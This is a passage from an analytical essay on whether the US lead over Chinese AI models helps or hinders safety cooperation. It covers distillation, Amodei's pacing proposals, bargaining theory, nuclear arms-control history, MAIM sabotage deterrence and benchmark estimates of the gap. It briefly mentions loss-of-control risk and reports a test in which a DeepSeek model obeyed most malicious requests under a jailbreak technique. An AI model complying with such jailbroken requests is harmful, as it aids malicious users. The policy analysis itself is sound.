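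Lambert may be too quick to discount it, since Anthropic found Chinese companies harvesting grades and practice tasks for this kind of training. But distillation has limits. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carried by The Straits Times. It reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model, but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. Anthropic agrees that advanced chips are still needed.

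ChinaTalk's estimates of the Chinese lag with and without diffusion differ by about seven months. That difference covers all the channels of diffusion together, which suggests that distillation alone shortens the lag by less than that.

Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic announced on October 12 that new safeguards had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If the Chinese strategy depends mainly on distillation, models trained since then should fall further behind, unless their developers can get what they need from other American companies. If Lambert is right, the safeguards will make little difference.

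### The durable lead assumption

Some politicians and companies want to put off safety rules until their country has won the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the evidence of diffusion to argue against this policy. It makes sense only if moving faster now can produce a lasting lead, an idea Abiri calls the durable lead assumption.

People who assume the leader will stay ahead expect one of three things to protect it. Rivals may be unable to afford the data centers, export controls may keep the best chips from them, or customers may find it too much trouble to switch products. Abiri replies that the American lead over China shrank even with the first two protections in place. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the lead fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, although American AI companies raised $109 billion in private investment in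 2024 and Chinese ones raised $9.3 billion.

This is a strong argument against expecting money and chips alone to secure a long lead, but it has two weaknesses. First, Abiri gives no evidence against the third protection, customers who don't switch. Second, a lead may not have to last long. Abiri accepts that sacrificing safety rules might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits, and in Bostrom's example a six-month lead is enough. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff can therefore agree with Abiri about diffusion and still want to race.

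### Cheaper training also helps the leader

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, makes the main reply to the argument from falling costs. When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a model of a given ability, which the paper calls the access effect. But each developer can also build a better model with the money it already has (the performance effect), so the developer with the most compute still gets furthest.

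Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on each new model, the follower spends $100 million, and the cost of any given ability falls by 70% a year.

| | Cost of matching the leader's present model | What the leader's $1 billion would have cost to match today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| After one year | $300 million | $3.3 billion |
| After two years | $90 million | $11 billion |

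The follower can afford the leader's present model after about 23 months, but by then the leader has advanced and the follower is still 23 months behind. Falling costs guarantee that the follower eventually reaches any given level, but in this example they never shorten the lag.

The example also shows that cheaper training can't fully explain how close Chinese developers are. Their lag averaged seven months up to the end of 2025, compared with 23 months in the example. Diffusion and yearly budget growth may each explain some of the difference. Chinese developers may also put a larger share of their compute into their best models, which would make the effective ratio smaller than 10 to 1.

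Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument is correct as far as it goes, but it supports a lasting gap more than a widening one.

### Where closed models might pull away

Lambert expected the gap to widen and was surprised that it didn't. The three top American companies have vastly more compute, data and users than any developer of open models, yet the best open models stayed about six months behind. One explanation Lambert suggests is that performance rises with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase then adds about the same amount of ability, so a company with ten times the compute stays a fixed distance ahead.

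Even so, Lambert expects the closed American models to draw clearly ahead, and as an advocate of open models has no obvious motive to say so. Lambert's reason, given in Interconnects, is that developers now improve their models increasingly through practice on real work. When a programmer uses Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the company sees a real problem, often learns whether the model solved it, and may be able to train directly on that feedback. A rival can't get this experience from published papers. Developers of open-weight models are at a particular disadvantage because many of their users run the models on other companies' computers.

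Lambert also expects money to become a problem for the Chinese developers of open models, perhaps before the end of 2026, and to affect their models three to nine months later. K3 attracted users whose work could help Moonshot improve its next model, but Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve them all.

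## The case that a large lead makes cooperation easier

Anthropic wants the gap to widen partly because it thinks talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead in capability. It makes this claim in its May 2026 paper without giving a historical example, and its reasons are spread across the rest of the paper and several essays by Amodei.

There are three reasons to think a large lead makes cooperation easier. A leader with time to spare can use it to make AI safer. A strong country can set the terms of an agreement. And a follower with little hope of winning has less reason to take risks to catch up. The spare time would be useful even if China never agreed to anything, but the other two benefits depend on how China reacts.

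### Spending a lead on safety

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, which Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* summarizes, Amodei had already proposed using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and using part of that time to build safeguards. He feared that if the countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead, because each would have to worry about the other dominating it as well as about the technology's dangers.

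Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is a small example of a developer using its lead without needing China's agreement. The model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic says that with access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that people expect China to have an equally good model within months. If a Chinese company had been only a week behind, attackers might have had a similar tool before defenders could finish their repairs.

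### Amodei's two proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He now thinks that spending another year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants to slow down and keep the lead as large as possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an unresolved tension between these aims, but they are compatible if the United States slows China down even more than it slows itself. The chip controls and measures against distillation in Amodei's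 essay are meant to do this.

The September essay also describes four levels of agreement with China:

- a ban on AI help with biological weapons;
- tests of powerful models for dangerous abilities before release;
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself;
- a full pause.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would start with narrow agreements. He argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later. He thinks a full pause is unlikely because it would be very hard to verify.

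The second part of Amodei's essay, published on November 30, covers American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his main proposal for slowing automated AI research. A developer that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

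*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei's new essay deals with China only briefly. Amodei thinks the American lead is already big enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also says the United States has ways to hold China back, and he backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Whether that is right depends on how much of the lead a wait would use up. The table shows the worst case, in which American progress stops during the wait while China's continues at full speed.

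| American lead | Share used by a 60-day wait | Share used by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 66% | 99% |
| 7 months | 28% | 42% |
| 12 months | 16% | 25% |
| 24 months | 8% | 12% |

One wait should set a developer back by less than its full length, because the developer could still use its older models for research. If research went two-thirds as fast without the new model, a 90-day wait would set it back 30 days. Chinese developers would also have less new American work to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that with limits on compute or automated research, the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it.

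However, a developer would have to wait again after each big advance. In the worst case, two 90-day waits would use up 180 of the roughly 213 days in a seven-month lead, and a third would put China ahead unless the United States had regained some of its lead in between.

These figures support Amodei's view that a lead provides time. They also suggest that the United States could adopt his waiting period now, since he puts its lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months. A longer lead would matter more for the extra year or two he hopes to gain, about the length of the 12 to 24 month lead Anthropic wants by 2028.

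### Setting the terms

Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and other issues. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes how this might work through a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and staying out would put them at a greater disadvantage as AI became more powerful.

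However, the leader has leverage only if it is willing to trade something. China wants advanced chips, but the American lead depends on withholding them. If the United States sold China chips in return for a safety agreement, it would give up part of the lead that was supposed to secure the agreement. If it refused to sell them on any terms, China would have no reason to make concessions for them. Amodei's position is close to a refusal, since he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

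China could in principle get chips by joining the coalition, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, so the party would have to give up tools it values. Beijing is unlikely to see the offer as serious.

Leverage also matters less for some agreements than for others. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would protect China too, so the United States shouldn't need a large lead to negotiate one. Persuading China to accept a full pause would be much harder, because a pause could keep it in second place.

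In the 2025 interview, however, Amodei said that China had shown little interest in American safety initiatives, and that only a really convincing danger to human civilization could change this. If he is right, better evidence of the danger might do more for cooperation than a bigger lead.

### Whether a distant follower takes fewer risks

A large lead could make a follower more careful, because it would have little to gain from risks such as skipping safety tests. Suppose skipping the tests saves two months. A follower that is one month behind would move into the lead, but one that is 18 months behind would still be 16 months behind.

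But a large lead discourages the follower only while the leader keeps it. If the leader spends 17 of its 18 months on safety, the follower is again one month behind and just as tempted to skip its tests.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have built a formal model of this problem, according to The New Indian Express. In the model, a leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't stop it. Amodei's remark about a convincing danger is consistent with this result.

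### Whether a leader would spend its lead

A lead gives the leader time for safety work, but the leader may prefer to stay ahead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. People who worry about losing the race give little weight to China's measured lag and point to its other strengths, such as electricity and talent.

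Qian thinks many of these worries are misplaced. For example, of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

American officials have given some grounds for that fear. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call because he wanted to keep the American lead, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Neither man suggested how large a lead would allow the United States to slow down.

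Companies have a further problem, because no single company holds the American lead over China. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them waited 90 days and the others didn't, it could fall behind its domestic rivals even though the country stayed well ahead of China. A larger national lead would not fix this. American developers would need a law or an agreement that bound all of them, which is why Amodei asks for legislation.

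Anthropic voluntarily delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But six weeks is far short of a year, and the company is still competing hard. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who expects Anthropic to spend the money from its stock market listing on reaching self-improving AI before its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

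### How a large lead looks from Beijing

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He was arguing that democracies should stay ahead, but a Chinese official could just as easily take the comparison as a reason never to accept being behind.

The United States could promise not to exploit its advantage, but China would have little reason to rely on the promise. The larger the lead became, the more the United States could gain by breaking its word and the less China could do about it. Under Amodei's timetable, the American lead would also grow for three to five years before the main negotiations, so China would do better to bargain now or put everything into catching up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China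 continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September essay called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. A state newspaper would probably attack chip controls whatever proposal came with them, so the editorial is weak evidence that the controls spoiled a real chance of agreement. Chen also reports that the two governments were planning to discuss the risks of frontier AI that same month. The controls had not stopped them from planning talks, though talks would commit them to far less than a slowdown would.

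### Ding's objection

Ding lists the claim that a neck-and-neck race is dangerous as one of Anthropic's unfounded assumptions. He writes in ChinAI that he isn't convinced a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes, and he asks researchers to study the question more closely. He cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors sometimes makes a race safer. That finding is about the number of competitors rather than the size of the lead, so it supports his doubt only indirectly.

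Ding's point about chips is stronger. Governments might one day check compliance with an AI agreement using chip features that report how the chips are being used. If export controls push China to use chips it designs itself, features built into American chips would not help check China's compliance. Ding accepts that the controls may still be worthwhile despite this drawback, but says their supporters should acknowledge it.

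Evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions is a reason to want them to reach dangerous capabilities later, but it doesn't show that they would become more cooperative if they were further behind. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

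The best answer to Ding is the more modest claim that a lead makes caution possible but doesn't guarantee it. A country seven months ahead can wait 90 days and still be ahead, while a country three weeks ahead would risk losing its lead. This is a good argument for the United States to take precautions on its own, but it gives much less support to Anthropic's claim that China would be more willing to cooperate with a rival far ahead of it.

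## The case that near-equal rivals cooperate better

China might bargain more readily with a rival it still had a chance of matching. On this view, two countries accept limits when neither expects to win. A country sure of winning gains little from an agreement, and a country far behind would be giving up its chance to catch up.

Suppose a race is worth 100 points to the winner and nothing to the loser, but carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If two equal countries race, each can expect 40 points. An agreement to split the 100 points evenly gives each of them 50, so both should sign. But if one country has a 90% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, it can expect 72 points from racing and will reject an even split.

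But an uneven split could still leave both better off than racing. If the leader took 75 points and the follower 25, the leader would do slightly better and the follower much better, since the follower could expect only 8 points from a race. A large lead therefore doesn't rule out an agreement. However, the follower has to trust the leader to hand over the 25 points later, when the leader may be strong enough to keep them.

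### Promises when power is shifting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries ever fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that is gaining power can promise to show restraint later, but nobody can enforce the promise, and once the country is stronger it will have reason to demand more. Its weakening rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even if the rival doesn't expect to be attacked.

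Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria. But a stronger Russia would have had strong reason to break that promise. He thinks this made Germany much more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself.

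Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let d be the share of the stakes that fighting destroys, and Δ the increase in the rising country's chance of winning a war. If both countries care enough about the long term, the declining country prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose war destroys 20% of what is at stake, and the rising country's chance of winning will go from 50% to 90%. If its rival fights now, the rival can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. If the rival waits, the rising country will settle for no less than it could then win by fighting, which is 90% of 80%, or 72%. That leaves the rival 28% at most, so it fights now. If the rising country's chance were going to reach only 60%, waiting would leave the rival 52%, and it would keep the peace.

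If the gap in AI is widening, the leader is the country gaining power. The theory therefore explains why, under Amodei's timetable, China would doubt American promises of restraint.

The condition also suggests that China would not respond with open war. No shift in power is large enough to justify a war that destroys at least half the stakes, and a nuclear war would destroy far more. Sabotage would destroy much less. If it destroyed 5% of the stakes and could settle the contest as a war does, a shift of just over five percentage points would justify it. Sabotage usually only delays a rival, so the true threshold is higher, but sabotage is still a more plausible response than war.

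Fearon mentions one solution, in which the rising country gives up some of the sources of its new strength. In AI those sources include chips, which a leader could sell to its rival or agree to stop accumulating, but American export controls restrict such sales.

However, the commitment problem depends on how quickly power is shifting rather than on how large the gap is. A large but stable lead wouldn't cause it, and two equal countries could face it if either might suddenly pull ahead. Equality can also bring another of Fearon's causes of war, which is that each side has reason to hide what it knows about its own strength. In 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan knew its forces were better than Russia thought, but couldn't prove this without weakening its war plans. AI companies keep many of their best models private, so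 two closely matched countries could each believe they were ahead.

### What nuclear history suggests

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons when the balance between them was very uneven and again when it was roughly equal.

| Proposal | Balance at the time | What it would limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only the United States had atomic bombs | All nuclear weapons | No agreement |
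| Partial test ban, 1963 | About 28,000 American warheads and 4,000 Soviet ones | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Signed |
| Freeze on missiles and bombers, 1964 | Much the same as in 1963 | The size and quality of both nuclear forces | No agreement |
| SALT, 1972 | Rough parity | Missile launchers and missile defenses | Signed |

The Baruch Plan, which the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States had about nine bombs and offered to give them up once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. This was a commitment problem, because the American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own program while the United States still had its bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans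 would have known how to build more. The Soviet Union continued its program and tested a bomb in 1949.

But the plan might have failed between equals too. It required foreign inspectors throughout a very secretive country, and it took away the Soviet veto over punishments. The United States also made an offer despite its monopoly, which the simplest version of the theory would not predict.

The 1972 agreements, the first from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), support the view better. One froze the number of missile launchers and the other limited missile defenses. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers to the United States' 1,054, but the United States had more bombers and more warheads on its missiles. In 1964, the Soviet Union had rejected an American proposal for a freeze that would have left it far behind.

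SALT also did not limit missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at different targets, a technology in which one side was clearly ahead. The United States had begun to deploy them, and the Soviet Union had not. Both went on to add thousands of warheads. This fits the idea that countries agree to limit weapons in which they are about equal. But by 1972 satellites had also made it much easier to count the other side's launchers, and relations had improved, so parity may not have been the main reason for the agreement.

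The test ban counts against the rule, since the United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed it. Radioactive fallout harmed both countries, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. The treaty also allowed underground testing, so neither side had to stop developing weapons. American officials had also shared ways to prevent unauthorized detonations in the same period, while the United States was ahead.

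These cases suggest that rivals can make agreements about a shared danger whatever the balance of power between them, and that parity matters more when an agreement would lock in their relative strength. For AI, parity would then matter mainly for a joint slowdown. The evidence is thin because all four cases come from one rivalry.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think rivals would not let one country reach a decisive lead. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any country that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

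MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But MAIM relies on acting early rather than on retaliation. A country that saw a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, would start with covert sabotage, then could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel with the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, under which the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to each other's missiles.

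In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja give the clearest example of what should provoke sabotage: a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They hope deterrence would hold for some years and lead to agreements that each side could check. They are defending Hendrycks's proposal in a publication that his center funds.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires only that each rival be able to wreck the other's AI projects, which a country years behind in AI might still manage. If it works, a distant follower has bargaining power, and a large lead is less useful to its holder than Anthropic supposes.

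The premise that no great power would tolerate a rival's decisive lead is plausible but unproven. The Soviet Union lived with an American nuclear monopoly for four years and responded by building its own bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Critics have also questioned whether the threat would work. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. The proposal also assumes that a rival can detect dangerous progress in time to stop it, but David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, thinks fully automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this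 would take months or years, and that countries could agree to act earlier.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND raise the hardest problem, which does not depend on any timetable. A country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined rival, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers. That is a reason to expect the rival to be delayed, but not to expect it to stop. To deter the rival, the saboteur would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as a military attack on a nuclear power.

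### Whether racing serves the country that races

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing for a lead is against each country's interest. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They start with the usual picture of a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, and then revise the payoffs in three steps.

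| Outcome for one country | Usual picture | Add the dangers of a race | Doubt that winning is decisive | Add the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A race is more dangerous than its supporters think. Teaching AI systems to do what their makers intend would remove one risk, but it wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse or a preventive war. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives.

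Winning may also be worth less than it seems. A country's AI might need to be many generations ahead for it to dominate its rivals, and they could steal its models or sabotage its data centers before it gained that lead.

In the last column, holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back. In the column before it, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but even the order supports their conclusion only after the final step. Their conclusion therefore requires cooperation to bring large benefits, which supporters of racing doubt.

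Even in the last column, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, because they think no country is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to do the same. Fearon thought two countries with payoffs like these could easily reach an agreement by talking. If he is right, a failure to agree would suggest that at least one government sees the payoffs differently.

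Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung returned to the subject in October 2026 with Matthew Rendall. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they warn that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. The last danger is new, because the weapons in earlier arms races could not take control themselves.

Rendall and colleagues also respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States spend some of its time on safety and then negotiate from strength. The plan depends on China not attacking before the United States reaches superintelligence, and on Washington then making safety a priority. Rendall and colleagues doubt both assumptions, though they give good reasons to think a preventive war is unlikely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking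 a nuclear power over a computing project would be extremely dangerous. If such a war is unlikely, the risk of one is a weaker objection to a large lead.

They find it not at all clear that China is racing toward superintelligence, at least in public, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. They also recommend that countries share methods for controlling AI even without an agreement, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. That advice applies equally to close and distant rivals.

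### Whether a close race rushes everyone

Supporters of a large lead object that near-equal rivals have the most reason to hurry, because even a short safety test could let a rival overtake the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

This objection is compatible with the case for parity, because parity can make an agreement more attractive while making the period before it more dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union survived such a period partly because, by 1972, each could destroy the other no matter how many missiles its rival added, so a few months' lead in building them was worth little.

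A few months' lead in AI could be enough for one project to dominate the rest, as six months is in Bostrom's example. Near-equal rivals would then resemble the two gunslingers Fearon describes. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't build trust through repeated dealings, because a single betrayal may be fatal.

The most important question is therefore whether automated AI research can turn a short lead into a decisive one. If it can, parity is unstable and gives little reason to expect cooperation. Otherwise, near-equal rivals have time to bargain, and the main danger is that they cut safety work in the meantime. Experiments and the companies' own testing records can help show how likely they are to do so.

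The best evidence for the rest of the argument would be a proposal that China rejected when it was a year behind and accepted when it was three months behind, much as the Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1972. If both governments accepted limits after a serious accident, whatever the gap at the time, that would suggest that fear of a shared danger matters more than parity, as it seems to have done in 1963.

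## How large the gap is now and which way it is moving

Some estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models level with the best American ones, and others put them eight months or more behind. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests analysts choose and how they convert scores into months of lag.

The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are different, though analysts also tend to treat them as the same. They overlap heavily because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its strongest models private, and Amazon's Ergo is an American open-weight model.

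### Votes by users

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap has "effectively closed." The claim relies on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%.

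The percentage means very little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change nothing about who beats whom, but it would cut the difference to 1.6%. It is more useful to ask how often users would prefer the higher-rated model. With a lead of d points, the standard chess formula gives

share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a lead of 39 points, the American model would win 56 votes in 100. This narrow lead in popularity could hide a wide lead in ability, because two models may write equally good emails even if only one can finish a day's programming unaided.

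Gaps on Arena have also widened at times. The American lead over China was larger in March 2026 than in February 2025, when it was 5 points. The lead of closed models over open-weight ones fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then rose to 49. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that a high rating partly reflects adaptation to Arena. Developers can try out several versions of a model there, and training on Arena-style conversations raises a model's results.

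### The Artificial Analysis indexes

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from tests of office work, programming, science and general ability into a weighted average, the Intelligence Index. In one test, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models produce files for 220 tasks and a panel of judges compares the results in pairs.

Artificial Analysis replaces its tests from time to time, so scores from different versions can't be compared. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026 and 44 in September, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. The score fell because the tests had changed.

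The biggest change came in late October, when Artificial Analysis put 60% of its index's weight on questions that are private or have hidden answers. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had scored 55 on the old version, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On the new version it scored 46 and was 12 points behind, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

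That fits a pattern Epoch AI also describes, in which open-weight models do worse against closed ones on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to raise public test scores. Questions from public tests can also end up in a model's training data. But the October change doesn't isolate this effect, because the new version also gives more weight to long tasks that models carry out as agents. K3.1 Pro's results were also very uneven. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, but it had the best score of any model on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0.

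Artificial Analysis publishes a separate Progress Index, which puts models released since November 2022 on one scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses it to calculate each open-weight model's lag, counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

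Even for this one model, the lag depends on which release date is used. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

| Date | What it marks | Days behind Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| October 23 | First Chinese model at this level | 52 |
| November 4 | First open-weight model at this level | 64 |
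| December 3 | Raschka's latest comparison | 93 |

In late October, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind on the new Intelligence Index, but the best model with published weights was 26 points behind. The open-weight gap fell to 12 points when Moonshot published the weights of an existing model.

The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Without Chinese developers, the open-weight lag would therefore be about six months.

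The practical gap is wider still for people who want to run an open-weight model on their own machines. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware reports that in September, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses a method from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers still need comparable marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the idea, which is to place the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test on one scale. The predicted score of a model on a test is

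score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, and one with an ability of 160 should score 73%. Epoch AI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared through other models that link their tests.

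Scores on the index are meaningful only relative to one another. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete half the time. At that rate, an 8-point lead would mean handling tasks about three times as long.

To measure the Chinese lag on a given day, Epoch AI finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day. It treats scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and ranged from four months to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of rankings, but an American model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) throughout.

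A small change in a score can change the lag by months. In Epoch AI's original data, the best Chinese model at the end of 2025 was 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. That was too far below to count as a tie under Epoch AI's rule, so the lag was more than eight months. In data from 2026, revised scores put DeepSeek V3.2 only 0.8 points below o3, which counts as a tie. The lag is then measured from August 2025, when GPT-5 took the lead, and is less than five months. An average over many days is much more reliable than the lag on any one day.

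Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months up to October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. The 2026 estimate uses a lenient standard for catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the model's main score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

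The average gap up to 2025 is longer for Chinese models than for open-weight models, partly because the best open-weight models weren't always Chinese. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mixtral were among the leading open-weight models on Arena in 2023 and 2024.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4

One of the longer estimates of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on cybersecurity, programming, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the best Chinese model so far and about as good as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and that the gap was widening.

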